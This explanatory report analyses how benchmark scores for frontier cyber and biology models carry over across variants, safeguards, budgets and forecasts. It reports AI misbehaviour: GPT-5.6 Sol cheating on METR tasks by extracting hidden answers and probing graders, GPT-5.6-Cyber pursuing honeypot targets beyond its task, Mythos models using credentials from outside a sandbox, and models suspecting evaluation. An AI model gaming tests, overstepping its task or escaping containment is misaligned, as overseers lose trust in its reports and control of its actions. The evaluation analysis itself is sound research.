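When OpenAI tested two of its specialised models side by side in August, GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber, even though its score of 32.1% is lower than the 39.5% reported earlier for GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI ran the August comparison in a new internal version of ExploitGym with tighter security. The earlier score therefore very likely came from different test conditions, and only scores in the same column are safe to compare.

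It isn't certain which model scored 25.95%. Machine Heart attributes the score to GPT-5.5, the general model, and CyberMaterial to an earlier preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber that OpenAI had given to some defenders. The rise to 39.5% shows the effect of specialised training if Machine Heart is right, or the improvement between two versions of the specialised model if CyberMaterial is. Either way, two variants with nearly the same name scored 13.55 percentage points apart.

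That difference is about as large as the step from one generation to the next. In November, Astra scored 10.3 points above GPT-5.6-Cyber. The step between the two general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, was probably somewhat larger, since OpenAI had found in August that Sol did worse on ExploitGym than its specialised variant. GPT-6 Cyber scored 16.4 points above GPT-5.6-Cyber. These comparisons are rough because a point on one version of the test may not equal a point on another. But using the 25.95% to estimate the final GPT-5.5-Cyber's score would have produced an error about as large as ignoring a generation of progress.

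#### Ability or willingness

Refusals alone could explain the 6.1-point gap between Astra's 42.4% and GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5%. If the two models were equally capable and Astra refused tasks at random, refusing only about 13% of them would lower its score from 48.5% to 42.4%.

OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, "even when Astra does not refuse the request", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). This suggests a real gain in skill, although ExploitGym may not be among those tasks. OpenAI reported these results itself, and independent verification is limited so far, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

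The size of the gain also depends on how much room for improvement a test leaves. According to Machine Heart, GPT-5.5-Cyber beat GPT-5.5 by 13.55 points on ExploitGym (a test of writing exploits), 6.7 on SEC-bench Pro (finding flaws) and 3.8 on CyberGym (reproducing known flaws). GPT-5.5 already scored 81.8% on CyberGym, so it had few failures left to fix. Measured as a share of the older model's failures, the improvement was about 18% on ExploitGym, 18% on SEC-bench Pro and 21% on CyberGym. The larger point gain on ExploitGym therefore doesn't show that the training helped far more with writing exploits.

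The same calculation for the GPT-6 pair gives about 11% on ExploitGym. It gives 12% on a new test of attacking web applications without seeing their code, where IT-Administrator's *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd* reports 40.3% for GPT-6 Cyber and 32.0% for Astra. Within each pair, the gain was fairly even across tests, but it was smaller for the GPT-6 pair. Using the GPT-5.5 pair to predict GPT-6 Cyber's ExploitGym score from Astra's would have given about 53%, which is too high. Two pairs and five comparisons are very little data, and even these don't support a fixed allowance for specialised training.

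Specialised training can also make a model worse at related work. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on an OpenAI test in which a model searches a body of code for serious flaws and writes them up. OpenAI thinks this is because the specialised model sometimes writes shorter, less detailed reports. Such reports would be less useful to colleagues but would hardly make the model less dangerous as a hacker, so the reason for a lower score matters.

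OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.6-Cyber separately rather than giving it its parent's rating. It found that the new model had improved on some of the tasks it was trained for, but not enough to reach the Critical threshold. The separate evaluation was needed because OpenAI had set out to improve the skills that threshold concerns.

A model's behaviour needs retesting too. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a version of ExploitGym with honeypots, which are easy targets outside the assigned task that a model should leave alone. OpenAI reported in September that Astra never pursued them. In November GPT-6 Cyber pursued them in 0.07% of graded runs without extra safety instructions, and GPT-5.6-Cyber in 5.51%, according to IBTimes Australia. The training that made GPT-6 Cyber better at hacking evidently didn't undo its restraint. But The Vanguard USA reports that GPT-6 Cyber's training included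 a simulated evaluation modelled on the same incident. Its good result may therefore show less about how it would behave in unfamiliar settings.

### Safeguards

RemoteExploitBench is a recent OpenAI test in which a model attacks known flaws in widely used applications, such as GitLab and PostgreSQL, in a controlled environment. IT-Administrator reports that Astra refused every task and GPT-6 Cyber solved 95%. Astra's result doesn't show that it can't attack GitLab, because a refusal ends the attempt before the model has shown whether it could succeed. An ordinary scoring rule still records the refusal as a failure.

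If a model solves a share s of the tasks and refuses a share r, its score without refusals would be between s, if it would have failed every task it refused, and s + r, if it would have solved them all. Astra refused every task on RemoteExploitBench, so s is 0%, r is 100%, and the range is 0% to 100%, which provides no information about its ability.

Astra had Daybreak Blue access in this test, as it did when it scored 100% on ExploitBench. So the same model with the same access can score 100% on one hacking benchmark and zero on another, depending on which requests it refuses.

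#### Adjusting a score for refusals

Refusals can also decide whether a model passes a warning threshold. OpenAI gave Astra a 60-question multiple-choice test on the hands-on knowledge involved in making a biological weapon, with an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but its score rose to 90.00% when OpenAI counted refusals and incomplete safe answers as correct. These percentages correspond to 38 and 54 questions, so the increase came from 16 questions that Astra wouldn't fully answer.

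A tester could instead leave the refused questions out. Astra would then have 38 correct answers out of 44, or about 86%, still over the threshold. SecureBio, which tested Astra for OpenAI, handles refusals this way. The method's weakness is that it treats the refused questions as no harder than the rest. A model is likely to refuse the most dangerous questions, and those may well be harder.

OpenAI's method has the opposite weakness. Because it counts every refusal as a success, a model that learns to refuse more will appear more capable. Astra refused notably more than earlier models on some biology tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in some scores to this safety training rather than to greater ability. Counting refusals as successes gives an upper bound on capability, which is useful for deciding whether a threshold can be ruled out but bad for measuring progress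 from one model to the next. Someone extrapolating from these scores could mistake an increase in refusals for an increase in danger.

The cleaner solution is to test a "helpful-only" version, which almost never refuses, though it is also fine-tuned differently from the ordinary version. On three new biology tests, Astra's helpful-only version did slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting which coronaviruses enter which cells (0.45 against 0.42) and how a virus that infects bacteria evolves, but slightly worse at predicting the effects of changes to a human protein (0.35 against 0.40). The gaps are small and may be noise, but the helpful-only version didn't score higher on every test, which is a good reason to test both and use the better result, as OpenAI did for the protein test.

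#### Refusals inside and outside the model

Switching off the filters around a model leaves its trained refusals in place. OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced hacking requests, such as getting around a login or linking several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its filters on and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access, which removes the filters, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

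On this measure, variants differ much more than generations do. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, which is 37.7 points lower than GPT-5.6-Cyber. The general model that GPT-5.6-Cyber came from scored 93.5 points lower than GPT-5.6-Cyber. A tester who removed Sol's filters would have been almost entirely wrong to think that its safeguards against this kind of request were gone.

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models differ mainly in the safeguards around the underlying model. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "two configurations" of one new model, and the 5.2 versions follow the same pattern. Fable is widely available and has stricter safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is mainly for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Because the underlying model is the same, a hacking score for Mythos applies directly to Fable's underlying ability.

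A test of Mythos doesn't measure what a Fable user can get. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, another model answers it: Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security. A hacking test run through Fable could therefore measure a mixture of two models. Suppose that Mythos solves 80% of a set of tasks, Opus 4.8 solves 40%, and Fable's filters block half of the requests. Fable would score 60%. If Anthropic then loosened the filters to block only a fifth of the requests, the score would rise to 72% without any change in either model.

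The numbers above are invented, but the filtering did change between versions. In early testing of Fable 5.2, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1, and about 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. A comparison of the two versions on hacking tasks would not separate the effect of that change from any improvement in the underlying model.

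The configuration a developer should test depends on the threat. A thief who steals the weights gets the model without its outer filters and can also train away its refusals, so the relevant score is that of Mythos or a helpful-only version. For an ordinary customer trying to misuse Fable, the relevant test is of Fable as sold, with testers trying hard to get past its filters. SecureBio's work on Astra covered both threats by testing a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards. A high score without safeguards is a sound reason to require them on the public version, but it isn't enough by itself to justify withdrawing a public version whose safeguards work.

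### Harness and inference budget

When ExploitGym first appeared, GPT-5.5 produced working exploits for 120 of the 898 tasks, or about 13%. If Machine Heart's figure of 25.95% is correct, the same model later scored about twice as high when OpenAI tested it. OpenAI may have used a better harness, a bigger budget or a different selection of tasks. Reports also differ on the size of the benchmark; thezvi gives Mythos 5.2's result as 341 out of 869.

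The turn limit can also change how two variants compare. ExploitBench normally allows a model 300 turns, each of which is one round of acting and seeing the result. Under that limit, GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber and used less text for each task it solved. When OpenAI allowed 600 turns, the gap narrowed. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length, so a tight limit probably puts it at a greater disadvantage. Someone who saw only the standard result could conclude that the specialised model was clearly less dangerous at this task, but a patient attacker could continue past 300 turns.

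METR's tests of o1 in 2024 show how much a poor harness can lower a model's score. The model's performance improved significantly once METR began adapting its harness to it. With the adapted harness, o1 performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR still judged that about 70% of the remaining failures were likely spurious, for instance because the model used the tools incorrectly. METR hadn't received details of the tool formats OpenAI used in training. A customer who worked out those formats might have got considerably better performance from o1 than METR did.

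A high score is good evidence of what any variant with the same weights can do, provided that its users can get similar tools and a similar budget. Some users can't, so a result that took an expert team and hundreds of attempts may greatly overstate what a typical customer could do in an afternoon, though it's a fair guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

Changes in scoring create the same problem on a smaller scale. For Astra's card, OpenAI slightly changed how it scored ExploitBench and updated the systems that run it, which raised scores a little overall. This affects comparisons between Astra's score on one card and GPT-5.6 Sol's on another, but not comparisons within Astra's card, where OpenAI ran both models in the same way. Outside testers can avoid the problem by running both models themselves. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Irregular did this and found that Astra solved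 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

Several of these differences often occur together. GPT-6 Cyber differs from the public version of Astra in its fine-tuning, its refusals and its outer filters, and customers may run it with different tools. The table lists each difference separately.

| Type of difference | What carries over | What must be retested |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | High scores from a weaker checkpoint to a stronger one, and low scores from a stronger one to a weaker one | Skills that the later training aimed to raise or limit, and any score close to a threshold |
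| Fine-tuning | A rough idea of general ability | The skills it targeted, how often the model refuses, and whether it stays within its assigned task |
| Safeguards | Underlying ability, if the weights are the same and refusals didn't hide it | What users can get from the released configuration, including when they try to get around its safeguards |
| Harness and budget | High scores, for users with similar tools and resources | Low scores, using the tools and budget a determined attacker would have |

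## What a benchmark score leaves uncertain about the tested model

When a developer judges an untested model by a tested one, any error in the tested model's score carries over to the judgement. Suppose a company expects a successor to score 10 points higher than its tested model. If the tested model's score is 15 points too high, the prediction for the successor will be 15 points too high even if the expected gain is correct. If the company applies the same score to five variants, all five estimates will contain the same error, so comparing them won't reveal it.

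Extrapolation can also increase an error in the newest model's score. A company that estimates the next gain from its last two models uses the newest score twice, as the starting point and to calculate recent progress. If those models scored 30% and 50%, a straight line predicts 70% for the next one. But if the newest model should have scored 40%, the prediction should have been 50%, so a 10-point error in the score leads to a 20-point error in the prediction.

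### Ten attempts at one network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a cyber range called The Last Ones. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first scouting to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that one checkpoint of the model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint, which finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

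It would be easy to conclude that the success rate had doubled from 30% to 60%. But luck has a large effect on only ten attempts. A 95% confidence interval shows how large. It is a range of possible success rates, produced by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. One such method is the Wilson interval. If a model succeeds in a share p of n attempts, and z is 1.96 (the value for 95%), the two ends of the interval are:

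(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The interval runs from about 11% to 60% for a score of 3 out of 10, and from about 31% to 83% for 6 out of 10.

Many AI evaluations calculate confidence intervals with the simple formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that this formula understates uncertainty in small tests. In its simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a model fails every attempt, the formula gives an interval with no width, as if success were impossible. By contrast, the 95% Wilson interval for 0 successes in 10 attempts is 0% to 28%, so ten straight failures don't rule out a true success rate of 25%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail results, based on a comparison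 of methods on simulated and real data.

The intervals for the two Mythos checkpoints overlap between 31% and 60%, so a single success rate, such as 45%, could easily have produced both results. If the checkpoints were equally good and finished nine runs between them, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time. But they may not be equally good, since a similar calculation for the difference puts the newer checkpoint anywhere from 12 points worse to 60 points better. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change from 30% to 60%.

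Other evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint really was better. It finished AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier checkpoint had never finished it. But the ten attempts can't show how much better it was, which a developer would need to know to extrapolate.

Ties are just as uncertain. GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos checkpoint each finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but these results are compatible with a gap of about 36 points in favour of either model.

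More attempts would narrow these intervals, but they would all be on the same network. For this reason, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts The Last Ones as a single task. A model that beat it 90 times out of 100 might still struggle with a network with a different layout. AISI's collection of shorter hacking tasks has a similar limitation at its difficult end, where only six tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more.

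A single genuine success proves that a model can do a task, so a small sample is a much bigger problem for estimating how often it succeeds. OpenAI's tests for its High capability threshold include consistency, so a developer applying that standard also needs to know the success rate.

### How much computation a test allows

Luck can move a score up or down, but a small inference budget almost always lowers it. Testers usually measure this budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have given every model, including both Mythos checkpoints, a success rate of zero. The earlier checkpoint was still making progress when AISI stopped it at 100 million.

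A score that is still rising when the test ends is a lower bound on what the model can do. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, say the same of safety tests in general, because testers can't always bring out a model's full abilities. Refusals also hide ability, but testers can often see them, whereas a model that runs out of tokens looks the same in the results as one that could never have solved the task.

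A small token budget hides a model's ability on the longest tasks first. AISI found that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed budget that allows a full attempt at short tasks therefore cuts off the long ones, which are usually closer to the attacks that capability thresholds describe. AISI measures this with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving.

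AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens but might solve 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold. These numbers are illustrative, but they fit AISI's finding that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points. A 25-fold increase is between four and five doublings, so each would add a little over 5 points. At that rate, adding 25 more points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. Returns diminish quickly, but the early gains are cheap, since AISI's runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average.

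#### Why the newest models lose the most

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gain more from a large token budget, so a developer can't correct for a small budget by raising every model's score equally. They ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far more tokens than usual, let the models condense their earlier work, and allowed repeated answers. Newer models solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably.

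MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found no consistent trend in how much models gain per token, but found that the largest useful token budget has grown. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.) Both can be true if newer models gain at a similar rate but continue improving for longer. Either way, a developer that adds a gain measured at a small budget to a score from the same budget is likely to underestimate both the tested model's capability and its successor's improvement.

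A larger budget doesn't help on every test. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, which is often possible in hacking because an exploit either runs or doesn't. In AISI's hacking tests, models got automatic confirmation when they succeeded. A real attacker would often find out too, but might get fewer attempts before someone noticed.

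Unequal computing budgets at run time can also change which model looks stronger. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. MIRI estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation can make up the difference by using roughly 25 times as much computation when it runs. A claim that a model is "at least as able as the tested model" therefore needs to specify the budget for each.

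#### At what budget should a safety test run?

Developers may delay a release when a model crosses a capability threshold, but whether it does can depend on how long it can work during the test. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, raised this issue in a post quoted in the commentary *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he proposed reporting performance as a curve against computation and updating companies' preparedness frameworks to cover realistic heavy use.

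*OpenAI Learns to Limbo* speculates that a company could choose its testing budget to stay below a threshold. On OpenAI's chart of ExploitBench results, GPT-5.6 Sol was still improving at the largest budget shown, where it scored just below Anthropic's Mythos 5. A cut-off can have innocent explanations, such as cost, but the possibility that it was chosen to keep the score down is a good reason for developers to fix the budget before they see any results.

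AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking when extra computation stops helping a model solve harder tasks. This works only if that happens at a budget testers can afford. Goemans and colleagues describe a different approach, estimating what a person with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. The estimate depends on the threat, since a small criminal group might spend thousands of dollars on an attack, whereas a government could spend millions. A developer worried about its own internal use of a model should test with the budgets its staff have, which may be larger than any customer's.

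Irregular's measure, cost per success, divides the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. If attempts cost $10 each and 5% succeed, a success costs $200 on average. A benchmark table would show this model failing 95% of the time, but $200 per success would be cheap for an attacker who can retry safely.

### Tools added after the test

A model can become more capable after the test even if nobody retrains it. Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI distinguish three ways this can happen. The model can be given more computation, a better surrounding system (such as tools, detailed instructions or several copies working together), or access to restricted assets, such as a government's collection of undisclosed software flaws.

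Google DeepMind's Big Sleep shows what a good system can add to a model. It combined a language model with a code browser, a debugger and other tools, and Goemans and colleagues describe it as the first such agent to discover a zero-day flaw. Attackers can also build these systems, as a Chinese state-sponsored group did around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025. Training a leading model is very expensive, but a new set of tools can be fairly cheap to build, and people who know how it was built can copy it freely.

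Most of these systems add little. Standard tools are so common that a competent tester will have included them. But a developer can't anticipate every combination that someone will try after release, and Goemans and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as stronger models make better use of complicated systems. An old low score is therefore weaker evidence than a recent one. If the untested model works with newer tools, the developer should rerun the tested model with those tools before using it as a baseline.

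### When a model cheats

METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon but, unlike in the earlier examples, couldn't determine whether the model had solved each task. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy to improve its result. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade its work.

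METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is over five years of full-time work. This interval is so wide because METR excluded the cheating runs, which left it with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

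When a model cheats on a task, counting the attempt as a failure ignores the chance that it could have solved the task honestly, but counting it as a success gives it credit for work it didn't do. The choice is even harder in tests of hacking ability, since breaking into the marking system is itself a kind of hacking. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so rewriting the prompt could change the same model's measured time horizon.

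The choice changes how Sol ranks against other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. Anyone who uses Sol as the baseline for a successor has to choose between these two figures before adding any expected improvement.

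METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so it was using results from other models to interpret an inconclusive test. That's reasonable, but METR's conclusion about Sol isn't fresh evidence for the trend, because METR relied partly on the trend to reach it.

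### Full scores and remembered answers

Astra's 100% on ExploitBench shows little about how capable the model is beyond the test. Astra would have scored 100% even if it could also solve tasks twice as hard. A much better successor would get the same score, and so would a slightly worse one that could still solve every task in the set. The benchmark can't rank these models, and a chart of its scores would show progress stopping once models solved every task, even if they kept improving.

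A full score can support restricting a model at least as capable as Astra, but the developer can't use it to estimate how much more dangerous the next model will be.

AISI has the same problem with its shorter hacking tasks. The newer models succeed so often on the longest of these that AISI can no longer measure where their ability runs out. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, although it knows the resulting figures understate what the models can do.

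Contamination makes a full score even harder to interpret. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) explains that in a hacking test, a model with internet access can look up a flaw that is already public, even if the task wasn't in its training data. The test then measures how well the model uses known flaws, not whether it can find new ones. Cutting off the internet prevents this but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have internet access.

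OpenAI's replacement test used 20 V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra ran code of its choice on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. The test could therefore distinguish the two models, and the flaws' recent dates make it much less likely that Astra had memorised the answers.

The set has only 20 tasks, so even a model that solved them all could have a true success rate as low as 84% on similar flaws, by the Wilson interval. Its score on flaws in one browser engine also may not predict its performance on flaws in other software very well. As descriptions of these flaws spread online, later models may learn them in training, so OpenAI will need newer flaws to test Astra's successor. If those flaws are easier or harder, the two models' scores won't be directly comparable. OpenAI could solve this by running Astra on each new set alongside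 its successor.

### From the exercise to the threshold

Even with hundreds of runs, a large budget and no cheating or contamination, an exercise usually requires less than the threshold does. The table compares four exercises with OpenAI's definition of Critical in cybersecurity.

| Exercise | What the model has to do | What the Critical definition adds |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | Break into a deliberately flawed program or server | Real systems that people have worked to secure |
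| ExploitBench | Write exploits for known flaws | Unknown flaws in many critical systems |
| The Last Ones | Take over a small network from a starting point inside it | A new strategy against a hardened target, given only a broad goal |
| OpenAI's expert-led tests | Find and exploit unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system | Many such systems, without human intervention |

AISI acknowledges that its range has no active defenders and lacks security tools that real companies often have. Models also aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, so they could succeed with noisy methods that would get an intruder removed from a real network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access. AISI couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones, and is adding active defences to future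 ranges.

Gekker and colleagues suggest a threshold that would expose this gap. In their example, an employee of a power company or similar organisation uses a model to attack the organisation from inside. The model becomes dangerous when its code can move through the network with a high probability of evading standard security software. The Last Ones tests whether a model can move through a network, but not whether it can do so undetected. To measure both, testers would have to install the security software and count any run it detected as a failure.

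Gekker and colleagues also think experts should be able to agree on whether a result exceeds a threshold, and should settle the meaning before the test. OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't meet this standard well, as the dispute over the Hugging Face models showed. OpenAI's summary of its Astra finding is also looser than the definition. The definition requires exploits of all severity levels "without human intervention", whereas the summary omits the severity levels and describes work "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed occasional help from an expert would satisfy the summary but arguably not the definition.

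An unsuitable exercise can also make a model look less dangerous. The Cooling Tower range was meant to test attacks on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The earlier Mythos checkpoint never finished it because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Its failure is therefore almost no evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. Testers could have found out by starting some runs past the point where it got stuck.

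Although The Last Ones doesn't reliably show whether a model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical, it may still be a good guide to the danger for organisations with weak defences. There are plenty of these, and criminals can choose whom to attack.

### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model tries as hard in a test as it would elsewhere, and that assumption is getting harder to make. Help Net Security reports that, more often than any other recent Claude model, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. METR likewise saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment.

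A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't prove that it holds back. But if it did, its score would be too low, and the tester might not be able to tell. This problem affects high scores much less, because a model can't choose to show a skill it lacks. A working exploit, for example, is good evidence of ability whether or not the model thought it was being tested. The main exception is cheating, since a model that recognises a test may also look for ways to get marks without doing the task.

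In tests of behaviour, reassuring results deserve more doubt than worrying ones. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and gave them tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. The newer model may be much more restrained, or it may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. Anthropic also uses monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, outside tests and research into the model's internal workings. The transcripts are especially useful because they include real work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test.

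## Projecting the score of the next model

When a tested model falls short of a capability threshold, a developer considering restricting its successor has to forecast how much more capable the successor will be. In December 2025 OpenAI cited its scores of 27% and 76% and said it expected upcoming models to "continue on this trajectory". More explicit forecasts are based on time, training compute, or a model's general ability.

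### Time, computation and general ability

A time trend needs only past scores and release dates. The simplest is a straight line, y = a + bt, where y is the score, t is the time since the first model and b is the gain per year. For quantities that multiply, such as the time horizon, forecasters use a doubling time. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be:

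H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Projecting the next model's score from past scores assumes that whatever caused past progress will continue at the same rate. The forecaster doesn't need to know the cause, which makes the method easy to use but also prone to error if the cause changes.

A scaling law replaces the calendar with the computation used in training. Goemans and colleagues cite Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) among the papers that established a power law between computation and performance. A common form is:

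L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the computation and L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. E is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes. The developer estimates A and α by training smaller models. If α were 0.05, ten times the computation would remove about 11% of the loss above E. A developer can therefore predict a large model's loss before training it, as long as it trains the large model the same way as the small ones.

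Capability thresholds concern what a model can do, and a low loss doesn't directly show that it can, for example, break into networks. Ruan and colleagues (2024) tried to connect the two with "observational" scaling laws. They compared published models from many developers, reduced their benchmark scores to a few underlying abilities, and related those abilities to computation and to performance on harder tasks.

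The link between training computation and ability has since weakened. Goemans and colleagues point out that developers now put much more into the later stages of training, and that scaling up the first stage accounts for less of the total gain. Outsiders also often don't know how much computation was used to train a model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had to estimate Mythos Preview's size from its price, reasoning that it was probably about five times larger because it cost about five times as much to use.

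The third method uses a capability index, a single number for a model's general ability based on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula behind one such index. The probability that a model succeeds at a task is:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Item response theory relates a model's chance of succeeding at a task to the model's ability (θ), the task's difficulty (b), and how sharply the task separates weaker models from stronger ones (a). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Statisticians developed the theory for human exams, where different people may answer different sets of questions.

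A developer with an untested model is in a similar position. It can run some quick benchmarks on the model, estimate θ, and calculate the chance of success on a slow, expensive test whose a and b it knows from earlier models. For Anthropic's version of the index, thezvi gives the rule of thumb that five extra points roughly double the chance of success at a task. A chance above 50% can't double, so the rule makes more sense for the odds (successes divided by failures). A model that succeeds 30% of the time would then reach about 46% with five more points.

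The formula assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's ability, which implies that roughly the same tasks are hard for all models. Specialised training can make this assumption false.

### What comes after 27% and 76%?

Scores rose 49 points in three months, from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. A straight line through the two scores gives 125% in February 2026, which is impossible.

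Forecasters usually avoid impossible percentages by working with log-odds. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. Any forecast on this scale converts back to a percentage between 0 and 100.

A small gain near the top also counts as a large step on this scale. According to Help Net Security, Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% of the software flaws in an Anthropic benchmark and Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%. That is a relative increase of 10.2%, but it nearly doubles the odds of success.

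On the log-odds scale, 27% is −0.99 and 76% is 1.15. An equal increase for the next model gives 3.30, or about 96%. Other curves pass through the same two scores and give different projections.

| Curve | What repeats every three months | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | The score rises by 49 points | 125% |
| Exponential | The score multiplies by 2.8 | 214% |
| Shrinking failures | The failure rate falls by two-thirds | 92% |
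| Log-odds | The log-odds rise by 2.15 | 96% |
| Log-odds with a ceiling of 80% | The log-odds of the share of solvable tasks rise by the same amount | 80% |

The first two are easy to reject because no score can exceed 100%. The other three fit the data perfectly, since a curve with two adjustable numbers can generally be made to pass through two points. Telling them apart requires at least a third score, and usually many more.

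The ceiling in the last row is plausible. When Epoch AI built an index of hacking ability, it treated 65% as the highest achievable score on ExploitGym, because the benchmark's makers estimated that only 60–70% of its flaws allow the kind of attack the test requires. A forecaster who assumed a ceiling of 100% would expect progress that the test can't record.

The forecast also depends on the choice of baseline. GPT-5-Codex, the earlier coding model, scored 50%. Starting from there, the log-odds step is only 1.15, and one more such step gives a score of 91%, so the forecast failure rate is 9% instead of 4%.

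The projection also depends on the unit. If every challenge were equally hard, the two pass@12 scores would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 2.6% and 11.2%, and extending the trend in their log-odds would give 38% for the next model. That sounds much less alarming than the 96% projected from the pass@12 scores, but a model with a 38% chance on each attempt would almost always succeed at least once in 12 attempts.

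OpenAI could not have determined from any of these numbers whether the next model had reached High, since it later classified two models with the same capture-the-flag score differently.

### Testing curves on later data

With more scores, a forecaster can fit each curve to the older scores and see how well it predicts the newer ones. Epoch AI did this with eight curves and four measures of progress. It fitted each curve to an early part of the data, calculated the curve's errors on later models, then added one more data point and repeated the process. It mainly judged the curves by their error over the following six months.

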